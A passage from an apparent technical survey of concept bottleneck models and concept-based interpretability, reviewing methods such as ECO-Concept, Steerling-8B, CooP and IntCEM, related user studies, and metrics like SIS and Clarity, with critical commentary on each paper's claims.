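ECO-Concept, from *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), learns concepts without a predefined list. It adds 20 trainable vectors to RoBERTa, one for each concept. The vectors compete for attention to each word, so most words end up with only a few concepts. A concept's value is its attention summed over the text, and a linear layer predicts the label from the 20 values.

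Nothing so far makes the concepts understandable, so the researchers add a language model's judgement to the training. GPT-4o reads ten texts in which a concept is strongly active and describes what the highlighted words have in common. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, gets the description and highlights the matching words in other texts. If A is the concept's attention to each word and S is the smaller model's highlighting, training reduces

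β ‖A − S‖²

where β is larger for concepts with more influence on the label. If GPT-4o finds no common meaning, S is zero, which pushes the concept towards inactivity.

On seven datasets, ECO-Concept was at least as accurate as RoBERTa without a bottleneck. The largest gain was on the restaurant reviews of CEBaB (69.7% compared with 68.2%), and both models scored 94.1% on AG News. But a language model found a clear meaning in only 60% to 85% of the 20 concepts, depending on the dataset. The label predictor could still use the others.

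Because language models also guided the training, tests with people are more informative. Participants picked the odd one out among four texts, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. They were right 70% to 90% of the time with ECO-Concept and 63% to 85% of the time with Cockatiel, a post-hoc factorisation method for text.

Participants also tried to infer the model's answer from its explanation. Their accuracy on AG News was 70.8% without an explanation, 83.3% with Cockatiel and 86.7% with ECO-Concept. This test is easier than the one for CRAFT because participants saw an explanation of the answer they had to infer. If an explanation highlights sports words, for example, they can easily guess "sport" for that text without learning anything general about the model.

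Extracted concepts can also work as a bottleneck for text. Stammer and colleagues applied AnyBottle to a classifier built on the language model Gemma-2-2B. With about 94 sparse-autoencoder concepts, the bottleneck reached 90.4% balanced accuracy on AG News, 0.2 points below the classifier. A linear predictor with access to 31,477 directions did no better.

### Generating text through a concept layer

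A bottleneck that contains only the concepts "sport" and "business" can't determine the next word of a sentence. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues therefore place unlabelled units beside the concept layer of Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, for text generation. A final linear layer combines both sets of units to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

As with hybrid bottlenecks for images, the unlabelled units can learn the concepts too and make the named ones irrelevant. The researchers try to prevent this with adversarial training. A linear classifier tries to predict the concept from the unlabelled units, while the units learn to make its prediction as uncertain as possible by minimising

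Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the probability the classifier gives to concept k. With four news topics, the minimum is at 25% for each. This removes only what a linear classifier can read, so more complicated traces of the topic may remain.

The concepts are the labels of each dataset, so there are 2 for film reviews and 14 for DBpedia. The concept layer detected them almost as accurately as a Llama3-8B trained for that purpose. On AG News, the concept layer scored 94.4% and the Llama3-8B scored 94.9%.

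To test steering, the researchers set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, let the model write 100 tokens without a prompt, and used a classifier to check whether the text matched the concept. They also measured perplexity, which is roughly how improbable the text is under the original Llama3-8B, with lower values usually meaning more fluent text.

| Dataset | Steering success | Success without adversarial training | Perplexity | Perplexity of ordinary fine-tuned Llama3-8B |
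|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 82% | 57% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp | 95% | 69% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| AG News | 85% | 52% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| DBpedia | 76% | 21% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

Adversarial training made steering much more reliable. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues describe the results without it as close to random, but this understates them, because random text would match the chosen concept only about 25% of the time on AG News and 7% on DBpedia.

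They also say that the concept layer doesn't compromise the quality of the text, because text that lacks fluency can reach a perplexity of around 500. But perplexity roughly doubled on Yelp. Their table lists the ordinary model's steerability as "No", though one could ask that model for sports news in a prompt or add a steering direction to its activations. They didn't compare the concept units with these methods, so the results show that the units work as controls, but not that they work better than existing methods.

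In another experiment, a chatbot had two units to detect harmless and harmful requests and two to control its replies. It detected harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy, and its replies followed the chosen setting 91% of the time. The control units can also make the replies toxic.

### Steerling-8B

In February 2026, Guide Labs released *Steerling-8B*, a language model with a concept layer built in from the start of training. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion model that fills in masked tokens one block at a time and can fill those within a block in any order.

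Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a later technical report, describes a vocabulary of over 33,000 named concepts. An automated system extracted them from millions of documents and then labelled the training text in chunks. Training combines the concept's probability k at each token into one for the chunk:

k_chunk = 1 − Π (1 − k_token)

If a concept has a probability of 0.5 at each of two tokens, its probability for the chunk is 0.75. The label doesn't show which words express the concept, so the model can match it by activating the concept anywhere in the chunk.

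For each token, the concept layer splits the model's internal vector h into three parts. The vector k̂ is a weighted sum of named concept directions, û is a weighted sum of directions that the model learned without labels, and the residual ε is whatever remains. The score of a possible output token y is then

score(y) = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

where W_y holds the output weights for that token. This gives each concept an exact contribution to the score.

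The concept layer in Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* blocks nothing when the model runs normally. The residual ε is defined as h − k̂ − û, so the three parts always add up to h, the vector an ordinary model would have used. The equations therefore don't support the paper's claim that the layer "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". During training, Guide Labs randomly drops the residual and rewards the unlabelled directions for filling the gap. This should keep the residual small, but it doesn't limit how much passes through the unlabelled directions.

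The report's measure of concept contribution has the same weakness:

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

If the named concepts add 1 to a score, the unlabelled concepts add 6 and the residual adds 1, the concept contribution is 87.5%, but only 12.5% comes from named concepts. A high concept contribution therefore doesn't mean that a person can read the reasons for the prediction.

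Unlabelled directions can also be understandable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples such as British spelling and the word "you" in six languages. Names given to these directions afterwards need the same kind of testing as names given to neurons.

The report tests the names of the labelled concepts with people. Eight annotators rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well names fitted lists of characteristic words for 34 concepts. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar concepts 2.72. In an earlier stage, however, people judged that a word list formed a recognisable concept in only 55% of responses. The ratings also concern the vocabulary, so they don't show that the model's value for a concept is high only when the text contains that concept.

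### What the concept layer cost, and who has checked

Guide Labs says Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models also differ in their data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer. The report has better evidence from smaller models, which Guide Labs trained with and without the layer over a thousandfold range of computation. Guide Labs found that the layer reduced performance by a small amount that didn't grow with scale, and says the interpretability measures improved. The reduction is easier to keep small when unlabelled directions and a residual can carry information that the named concepts miss.

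All of these measurements come from the developer. A post titled *Steerling-8B* on the discussion site GreaterWrong argues that training concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The post doesn't test this claim, which is partly mistaken because any named concept with a non-zero contribution changes the output score. But that contribution could be small or depend on information the name leaves out. The report itself gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender.

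Outsiders can check some of this because Guide Labs has released a version of the model that anyone can run. The release doesn't include the training code, so the comparison between models with and without the layer is much harder to repeat.

Steerling-8B is also much smaller than leading language models and was trained with far less computation. It still performs worse than open models of its own size. Guide Labs estimates that the concept layer, which takes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, would take up less than 1% at the scale of leading models. This is an extrapolation, and it doesn't measure how much of such a model's reasoning the named concepts would cover.

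## Correcting concepts: which to ask about, and what real users gain

Correcting every concept in a CUB bottleneck means checking 112 values for each photograph. Most users will check only a few, so it matters which ones they check and whether their answers are right. Most experiments don't account for users' mistakes because they use an oracle that is never wrong.

### Choosing the next question

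In the earlier three-species example, the model mistook a crow for a magpie because it gave "white belly" a value of 0.8. It gave "black wings" 0.9 and "long tail" 0.4. Suppose a birdwatcher will answer only one question. Confirming the black wings leaves the prediction at "magpie", but correcting either the belly or the tail changes it to "crow", so a question chosen at random has a two in three chance of fixing the prediction.

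A policy based on uncertainty picks the concept whose value is closest to 0.5, which here is the tail. Setting the tail to 0 lowers the magpie's score from 1.2 to 0.4, below the crow's 0.8. The model now correctly predicts a crow, although its value for the belly is still wrong. Other policies estimate how much each answer would change the predicted label.

Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, combine both ideas in a rule called CooP:

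score = α × uncertainty + β × importance − γ × cost

Uncertainty is the entropy of the concept's predicted probability. For importance, let p be the probability of the currently predicted class. CooP computes p after each possible answer, averages these values weighted by each answer's probability, and takes the absolute difference between that average and the current p. Cost is whatever it takes to get an answer. CooP queries the concept with the highest score, updates the prediction and repeats. It chooses the weights α, β and γ using a small validation set.

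As printed, the importance term can be zero even when an answer would be very informative. If the answer is equally likely to raise p from 50% to 90% or to lower it to 10%, the average is still 50%, so the importance is zero. The uncertainty term may make up for this. On CUB, each term alone worked better than a fixed order of questions, and combining them worked best.

Chauhan and colleagues tested CooP on CUB, the knee x-rays and CheXpert (chest x-rays with 13 concepts). Asking about concepts in a fixed order learned from validation images beat asking at random on all three, and CooP beat the fixed order. The size of the gain is less clear, because the abstract reports 5–10% over competitive baselines after five queries, while the results section reports 20–25% over any fixed order. CooP still did much worse than Skyline, an oracle policy that uses the true label to find the most helpful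 concept at each step.

In their comparison of two bird photographs, the questions in the fixed order were about features such as bill shape and wing colour, which were visible enough for the model to infer. CooP's questions about the first bird were instead about the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were closed.

Chauhan and colleagues present this as CooP's main advantage, but a person looking at the same photograph couldn't see under the tail either. The oracle can answer because CUB's class-level labels record what the species usually looks like. A birdwatcher who can still see the bird could also answer, and a doctor who can examine the patient could answer similar questions. For someone who has only the image, CooP may select the questions they can't answer.

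### Training a model to use corrections

Ordinary bottleneck models never receive corrections during training. RandInt added random ones. *Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) then introduced the intervention-aware concept embedding model, or IntCEM. At each training step, a program corrects about a quarter of the concepts at random, then up to six more that a query policy selects. The policy is a small network trained alongside the rest of the model to imitate Skyline, which it can do because the true labels are known during training.

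If T is the number of extra corrections, the label loss is

(loss before them + 1.1ᵀ × loss after them) / (1 + 1.1ᵀ)

A mistake made after six corrections counts 1.77 times as much as one made before any, so training rewards the model for improving as it receives more corrections.

On CUB and CelebA, accuracy rose by about 10% when the oracle corrected a random quarter of the concepts, and IntCEM did better than every other model tested. The learned policy was at least as good as CooP and up to twice as fast to compute. But much of the benefit came from IntCEM's training. After many corrections, an IntCEM with randomly chosen concepts corrected was more accurate than an ordinary CEM with concepts chosen by Skyline.

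Without corrections, IntCEM was nearly as accurate as the CEM. At one setting it identified 78.0% of the CUB birds, compared with 79.0%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also found more leakage in its vectors, and they warn that it responds more strongly to any correction, including a malicious one. An honest mistake would presumably have a larger effect too.

### Trees that rank concepts

Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, choose which concepts to ask about by replacing the label predictor with a sum of small decision trees. Their method, FIGS-BD, rounds each concept to yes or no and trains the trees to reproduce the original predictor's scores. Each tree checks a few concepts, such as "long legs", and adds an amount to each species' score. The method recommends asking first about the group of concepts whose contribution varies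 most between species, since a mistake there could easily change the answer.

The trees lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 75.9% on CUB and from 51.8% to 47.9% on TravelingBirds, where the backgrounds change between training and testing. When the oracle corrected concepts, the trees overtook the linear predictor after three groups on CUB and after one on TravelingBirds. On TravelingBirds, the trees needed seven groups to match the accuracy that the linear model reached with 30. A group can contain three concepts, so correcting seven groups may take 21 questions.

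Some of this advantage comes from entering corrections as yes-or-no values, which suits the trees better than the percentile scores used with the linear predictor. But when Shen and colleagues kept the linear predictor and changed only the order of the questions, the trees' order still worked much better.

They also tested the method on text, with three PhD students labelling the concepts in a small set of misclassified news articles and restaurant reviews. One review praised the food and service but complained about loud music, and the model gave it five stars instead of four. Correcting the first group of concepts that the trees recommended fixed the rating, while no other order of questions did. Since the model had misclassified every example to begin with, the test couldn't measure how often a correction would make a right answer wrong.

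### Uncertain and mistaken answers

Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, studied how well corrections work when the person giving them is unsure. In simulations with handwritten digits and chest x-rays, they replaced definite answers with uncertain ones, such as a 70% probability that a concept is present. Corrections then helped much less, even at low levels of uncertainty. Training on uncertain concept labels restored some of the benefit, but too much uncertainty in training made the models worse.

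The workers who originally labelled CUB marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins and colleagues had to convert these words to numbers for the model, and the number they chose for "probably" sometimes changed accuracy dramatically. Corrections also worked markedly better with labels averaged over a species than with individual workers' labels. Oracle experiments that use class-level labels therefore probably overstate how much one person's answers would help.

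To get more detailed answers, the researchers had 89 people each describe two bird photographs, giving a probability for every plausible option in all 28 attribute groups. About half the photographs were ones the models usually got wrong. People tended to give probabilities that were too low for unlikely options and too high for likely ones. Most were reasonably well calibrated overall, but partly because they correctly ruled out many rare options, such as purple plumage.

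Some of these answers corrected a wrong species prediction, and others made a right prediction wrong. Correct answers can also do harm when a user gives only some of them, as the experiments on partial interventions found.

### How many concepts people will read

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how the number of concepts affects people, using 125 Mechanical Turk workers. Some saw example images instead of concepts. The others marked which concepts were present in a photograph of a scene, while the interface used their answers to update the scores of four possible classes. They then guessed which class the model had predicted.

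| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of present concepts recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Accuracy in predicting the model's answer | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

Even with eight concepts, people missed more than a quarter of those present. With 32, they spent less time on each concept and missed more. They predicted the model's answer hardly any better with the concepts than with the example images, and they took longer.

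The workers also chose between shorter explanations and longer ones that matched the model more often. Most (82%) preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend an upper limit of 32 concepts, while Koh and colleagues' bird model has 112. The workers were explaining a scene classifier, not correcting a bottleneck, but anyone correcting concepts would also have to recognise them first.

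### The largest user study

Many user studies, like those of ACE, test whether people understand concepts. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether concepts help people make better decisions. They ran two online studies. After exclusions, 363 people in one study judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure", and 342 people in the other decided which of two sparrow species was in a photograph, using concepts such as "striped chest".

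Each participant classified ten items and received no feedback. The researchers selected the items so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two. They randomly assigned people to one of four conditions: no help, the model's label alone, the label with six concepts, or the label with six concepts that they could change. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Condition | Emails | Sparrows |
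|---|---|---|
| No help | 76 | 73 |
| Label only | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and changeable concepts | 83 | 83 |

The model alone would have scored 80%. In the email study, all three kinds of help were better than no help, but they didn't differ significantly from one another. In the sparrow study, only the two conditions with concepts were significantly better than no help, and neither was significantly better than the label alone. Being able to change the concepts added at most one point.

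The participants' corrections were also very different from an oracle's. With sparrows, people changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones. With emails, where concepts such as "problem alert" are more subjective, they changed 22% and 9%. In both studies, about a third of the people who could change concepts never did.

Bogani and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the models, particularly their interactive part, can improve on support from a non-interpretable AI. For overall accuracy, this holds only when people who never changed a concept are excluded. In the sparrow study, the remaining 56 participants scored 86%, a barely significant improvement on the 79% scored with the label alone (p = 0.049). People who chose to interact may have been more careful, however. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it unlikely to be the whole explanation, because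 the same exclusion made no difference in the email task. That reply is fairly weak, since careful people might gain more in one task than in the other. Comparing everyone assigned to each condition avoids the problem, and it shows no significant benefit.

Showing people fixed concepts may reduce overreliance on the model. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. Changeable concepts showed no such significant advantage.

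With sparrows, most of the improvement came from photographs that the model classified correctly. People with fixed concepts were right on 90% of these, compared with 74% for people without help. On the photographs the model got wrong, unaided people scored about 69%, as inferred from the published percentages. People who could change concepts scored 60%, or 65% excluding those who never changed any. The differences on these photographs weren't statistically significant, but they give no sign that correcting concepts made people better at catching the model's mistakes than working unaided.

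Bogani and colleagues suggest that bottlenecks help most when users find the task difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people interact with them. This seems plausible, but the two tasks differed in difficulty, in the clarity of their concepts and in whether they used text or images, so the studies can't separate these causes. The sparrow study was also a favourable case, because the researchers chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand.

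### Clinicians and card players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) reported a much smaller study in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed skin conditions from ten photographs. The concept bottleneck model used 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right on seven of the ten photographs.

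Seven of the twelve participants changed at least one concept. They made 93 changes, 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. Almost half of the 93 were repeated adjustments or intermediate values, which Furby and colleagues interpret as signs that participants were unsure or were exploring how the model responds.

In the second study, 104 people played Blackjack with advice from an accurate or a less accurate model. Across both studies, the researchers report that concepts increased agreement between people and models but did not significantly improve accuracy. Every clinician saw concepts, so only the Blackjack study compared them with unexplained predictions. More agreement isn't necessarily good, because people can agree with a wrong answer, and the researchers found that trust was sometimes misplaced.

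Bogani and colleagues point out that neither study included people working without a model, and that each group of card players had only 13 members. We therefore can't tell from the clinical study whether a bottleneck improves diagnosis, though it does show that some clinicians will use the controls.

Furby and colleagues cite a more positive result from a document recommender, where users who edited concept values improved the accuracy of recommendations by 20–47%. Perhaps editing works better here because users know more than the model about what they want to read, whereas a layperson may know less than the model about sparrows.

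### Handing over only some decisions

Users often leave wrong concepts unchanged, so a model could indicate which concepts a person should decide, ideally only those the person is more likely than the model to get right. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) give each concept and the label an extra output that defers the decision to a person. *DeCoDe* (2025) also combines deferral with a concept bottleneck.

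The training objective adds a penalty of one point for each mistake and λ points for each decision the model hands to a person. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of misjudging a bird's wings and a birdwatcher has a 5% chance. With λ = 0.1, the expected penalty is 0.15 if the model hands over the decision and 0.20 if it keeps it, so it should hand it over. With λ = 0.2, the expected penalty for handing over rises to 0.25, so the model should decide. This objective is too hard to optimise directly, so Pugnana and colleagues train with a smoother loss and prove that, under certain conditions, minimising it also minimises the original objective. Training requires examples of the person's own answers so the model can learn where they tend to be wrong.

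They tested the method on small photographs of ten kinds of object, using class labels that people had given earlier. The 16 concepts couldn't distinguish some classes, such as deer and cats. With no penalty for asking a person, the combined system was right 98.4% of the time, and the model supplied 81.6% of the labels itself. With a high penalty, accuracy fell to about 83%, close to that of an ordinary bottleneck. The dataset has no concept answers from people, so an oracle supplied them.

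On CUB, the researchers simulated people who make mistakes about concepts, based on how uncertain the original annotators had been. A system that could ask these people about concepts did no better than one that could ask only about the species. When the penalty for asking was low, accuracy was nearly perfect, but only because the system left almost every species prediction to a simulated person who always knew the answer.

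For one photograph of a sparrow, the model deferred on five of the 112 concepts, and the answers corrected the predicted species. The five included the underparts, which were partly behind grass, and the back, which was barely visible. A simulated person can supply useful answers about these from recorded labels, but a real user would have to judge them from the same photograph.

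## What interpretability costs in accuracy, compared across the methods

Extracting concepts from a trained network leaves its accuracy unchanged, but the concepts may not match what the network computes. A concept bottleneck can lower accuracy. Concept embeddings and side channels can recover the lost accuracy by letting through information that the concept names don't describe.

The table collects a main figure for each method. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points unless marked otherwise.

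| Method | Change in accuracy | What the explanation gives up | Weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | None | People predicted a fox classifier worse with it (47%) than without it (60%) | The task defeated every method |
| CRAFT | None | Its reconstructions kept 40% of a network's correct "train" answers | One class |
| Concept whitening | Within 1 | All other axes stay unnamed | Only three named concepts |
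| Joint bottleneck | −2.4 on CUB, none on x-rays | Values can encode more than their names | −3.7 on CUB against a network given the same labels |
| Autoregressive hard bottleneck | −2.1 on CUB, −75.7 on MPI3D | Little, since only yes-or-no values pass | The baseline is another bottleneck |
| CEM | +3.7 on CUB | Vectors describe more than their concept | The baseline had no concept labels |
| Hybrid with 500 unlabelled units | +25.7 on CUB | Part of the answer has no named reason | Both models had only 22 concepts |
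| Label-free CBM | −2.4 on CUB, −4.2 on ImageNet | Raters rejected 13.5% of the names | The backbone already knew the 200 species |
| VLG-CBM | −1.3 on CUB | Random concepts came within 7 points of it | The backbone already knew the 200 species |
| Extracted concepts, selected per image | −1.7 on CUB, −1.6 on ImageNet | Concepts start without names | The backbone already knew the 200 species |
| CB-LLM (text) | −0.6 at worst | Corrected concept scores reveal the class | Easy tasks |
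| Steerling-8B | About 10% below similar models | Unlabelled directions and a residual carry the rest | The other models had more training |

The methods can't be ranked by these figures because the baselines differ too much. For example, the CEM's gain on CUB may come partly from concept labels that its baseline didn't have.

The zeros for ACE and CRAFT are also misleading, because these methods explain only part of the network's behaviour. A model that has to predict from the extracted concepts alone, like the one by Schrodi and colleagues, loses the accuracy that came from the unexplained part.

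Researchers have no agreed measure of interpretability to compare with accuracy. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) calls a model interpretable to a user if the user would reach the same answer as the model when given the same input translated into their own terms. On this definition, interpretability depends on the user and comes in degrees. Nobody can check it completely, because even 100 black-or-white pixels have about 10³⁰ combinations. A set of 112 yes-or-no concepts has even more, although concepts are supposed to shorten the check. Researchers therefore measure narrower properties.

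### How often a side channel changes the answer

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model depends on its side channel by switching it off. They describe every such model with the same formula, where x is the image, c the concepts, z the side channel's contents and y the label:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(z | x) p(y | c, z)

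The sum runs over all values of c and z. Switching off the side channel means replacing p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every image, so the answer depends on the image only through the concepts. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of images for which the answer stays the same. If switching off the side channel changes 300 of 1,000 answers, the SIS is 0.7. By the paper's formula, a score measured on 1,000 images is within about 0.043 of the true score, with 95% confidence.

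Debot and Marra use the same comparison in training. They subtract β × D from the objective that training maximises, where D measures how much the label probabilities change when the side channel is turned off. A larger β makes the model rely less on the side channel.

They trained five kinds of model, including CEMs, whose vectors they count as a side channel, on two tasks. The first was to judge from CelebA photographs whether a face was male, young or attractive, using other attributes as concepts. The second was to add two handwritten digits, using the identity of each digit as a concept. The digits fully determine the sum, but the CelebA attributes lack some of the information needed to predict the labels. For each model, they varied the penalty from 0 to 5 and plotted accuracy against SIS, keeping only settings that no other setting beat on both measures.

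Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on digit addition, where those with a flexible label predictor didn't need a side channel. With the penalty, these flexible models added digits accurately without relying on the side channel. On CelebA, higher scores came with lower accuracy, but the first improvements could reduce accuracy only slightly. The penalty lowered one linear model's accuracy on "young" from 84.94% to 84.75% and shifted its largest weights from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair.

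On digit addition, models with a simple label predictor were accurate only when they depended entirely on the side channel. The concept list was complete, but a linear label predictor couldn't compute the totals from it, just as it couldn't compute XOR in the earlier task, so the side channel supplied combinations of concepts. A rule-based model had the same trouble until Debot and Marra gave it rules from a decision tree, which made it nearly perfect in both accuracy and independence from the side channel.

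The difference between models with and without the penalty is probably exaggerated. A model with the penalty learns a suitable constant to use when the side channel is switched off. For models without it, Debot and Marra mostly inserted the average of the training values, which may not resemble any real value and could change answers for that reason alone.

SIS also depends on how common each label is. If 80% of faces were young, a model that always answered "young" with its side channel switched off would agree with a perfect model 80% of the time. SIS also doesn't test whether the concepts encode only what their names describe. A bottleneck that uses the exact probability of "black wings" to tell ravens from crows still has an SIS of 1, because it has no side channel.

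### Clarity: checking the concepts a model used

In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) check the concepts against labels for each image. Their score combines three numbers between 0 and 1: sparsity S, the share of concepts that are inactive for an image; precision P, the share of active concepts that the image shows; and task accuracy A.

Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

Clarity is the harmonic mean of S, A and P, so a single low value pulls it down sharply. A model with S = 0.95, A = 0.8 and P = 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.62 but a Clarity of 0.24.

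The tests used CUB and SUN, a collection of scene photographs with 102 attributes. On CUB, every method received the same 312 attribute names. The concept scores came either from CLIP's match between photograph and name or from a predictor trained on the attribute labels. Panousis and Marcos also trained a selection step that decides which concepts to use for each photograph. These are some of the CUB results:

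| Model | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 61.7% | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 55.5% | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM | 70.1% | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| CLIP scores, selected per image | 76.4% | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Trained predictor, selected per image | 77.5% | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The last two rows have nearly the same accuracy, but about half of the concepts are correct in one and fewer than a fifth in the other. Two example birds in the paper had 28 and 30 attributes marked, so picking attributes at random would give a precision of around 0.1, and Post-hoc CBM did hardly any better.

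CLIP by itself could barely recognise the bird attributes, with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.57, compared with 0.86 to 0.88 for the trained predictor. Yet the most accurate model in the study used CLIP's scores. It identified birds with 83.2% accuracy, even though only 15% of its active concepts were correct.

The ranking is less certain. The Clarity score reported for the standard bottleneck doesn't match the 0.71 calculated from the other numbers in its row. If those numbers are right, the paper's own best model beats the standard bottleneck by less than 0.01. Panousis and Marcos also acknowledge that some of the older methods were designed for much larger concept lists, so 312 fixed attributes may not suit them.

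In a user study, 50 people looked at the active concepts for 30 photographs and judged whether the model had classified each one correctly. Average trust in a model correlated at 0.97 with Clarity, 0.94 with precision and −0.47 with accuracy. Judging from the published p-values, these correlations cover only about eight models, too few to show that Clarity tracks trust more closely than precision does. The study measured whether people trusted the model, and that trust is useful only when the model is right.

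Clarity also doesn't account for a concept's exact score, which the label predictor still receives. It checks only whether an active concept is present, so the raven and crow model could pass with perfect precision.

### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) first trained classifiers to identify the bird species using only the 112 attributes that workers had marked for each photograph. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time. Image-based concept models usually exceed 70%, so they must be using information that these labels don't record.

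That something could be legitimate, because the workers made mistakes and a network may detect shades of colour that a yes-or-no label loses. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as a rough reference, not a ceiling.

They also found that the class-level labels agree with the workers' labels for only 82% of image–concept pairs. Bottleneck models reach about 95% concept accuracy on the class-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues infer that scores well above 82% require predicting what is typical of the species. That seems mostly right, although a model could also exceed 82% by correctly identifying what the image shows where the worker was wrong and the class-level label was right.

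**Bypassing the concept scores.** The next test compared each model's accuracy with that of a new linear classifier trained only on its concept scores. With class-level labels, the CEM scored 76.9% and the classifier 69.7%, a gap of 7.2 points. The gap for an ordinary joint bottleneck was 3.6 points. Since an ordinary bottleneck cannot bypass its concepts, its gap presumably comes from how the new classifier was trained, which could also explain part of the CEM's gap. The evidence that the CEM bypasses its concept scores is much stronger with image-by-image labels, where the gap was 15.3 points for the CEM and 1.0 for the bottleneck. A classifier given the CEM's vectors recovered all the missing accuracy.

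Saralajew and colleagues then limited how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on by using BagNets, networks that process an image in small separate patches. They again measured how well a linear classifier could name the species from the concept scores.

| What each concept score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
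| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Training the 33-pixel model jointly on species raised its species accuracy to 55.0% but cut its concept accuracy to 70.6%.

The fall from 72.1% to 42.8% is harder to interpret. Saralajew and colleagues attribute most of the lost information to context beyond the patch. But a small patch also can't show the shape of a wing, and, as they acknowledge, BagNets differ from ResNet50 in other ways. Saralajew and colleagues describe 42.8% as close to the 37.5% reference, but that reference comes from image-by-image labels, and the 33-pixel model trained on those labels reached only 25.2%.

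Even the patches were often in the wrong place. With class-level labels, the strongest patch was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the model tended to use the head for every concept. Image-level labels gave more even results, with 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

Blurring the body part that a concept describes lowered the CEM's probability for that concept by only 0.034 on average, barely more than blurring a random area did, but it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The concept list would have given a user almost no sign of why the prediction changed. The patch model's scores, which are on a scale twice as wide, fell by 0.437.

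The audit covers one dataset and didn't test corrections. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that future papers report the model's accuracy alongside the accuracy achievable from the concept scores alone and from the concept labels alone.

### Tasks where the true concepts are known

Nobody knows exactly which properties determine the label on CUB, so it is hard to tell a bad model from a bad concept list. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, avoid this problem by inventing tasks with a known rule. One task is to sort pictures of cartoon robots into two types, "Glorps" and "Drents", by features such as the shape of the head or feet.

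Skirzyński and colleagues compared concept models using several concept lists with an ordinary network, which was 88% accurate. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy before and after correcting every uncertain concept to its true value.

| Concepts | Bottleneck | CEM | ProbCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven in the rule | 84.5 → 92.0 | 84.2 → 89.2 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| Twelve that annotators would list | 77.6 → 85.7 | 85.8 → 87.6 | 86.1 → 86.1 |
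| The same twelve, labelled by CLIP | 71.9 → 53.6 | 84.8 → 84.8 | 82.1 → 73.8 |
| Twelve written by a language model | 72.7 → 64.1 | 85.3 → 85.2 | 83.0 → 68.7 |

Even with the right concepts, the bottleneck model was at first 3.5 points less accurate than the ordinary network, because its encoder misread some of them. The encoder did no better than chance at detecting whether a robot had knees. Correcting these errors made the bottleneck model more accurate than the ordinary network.

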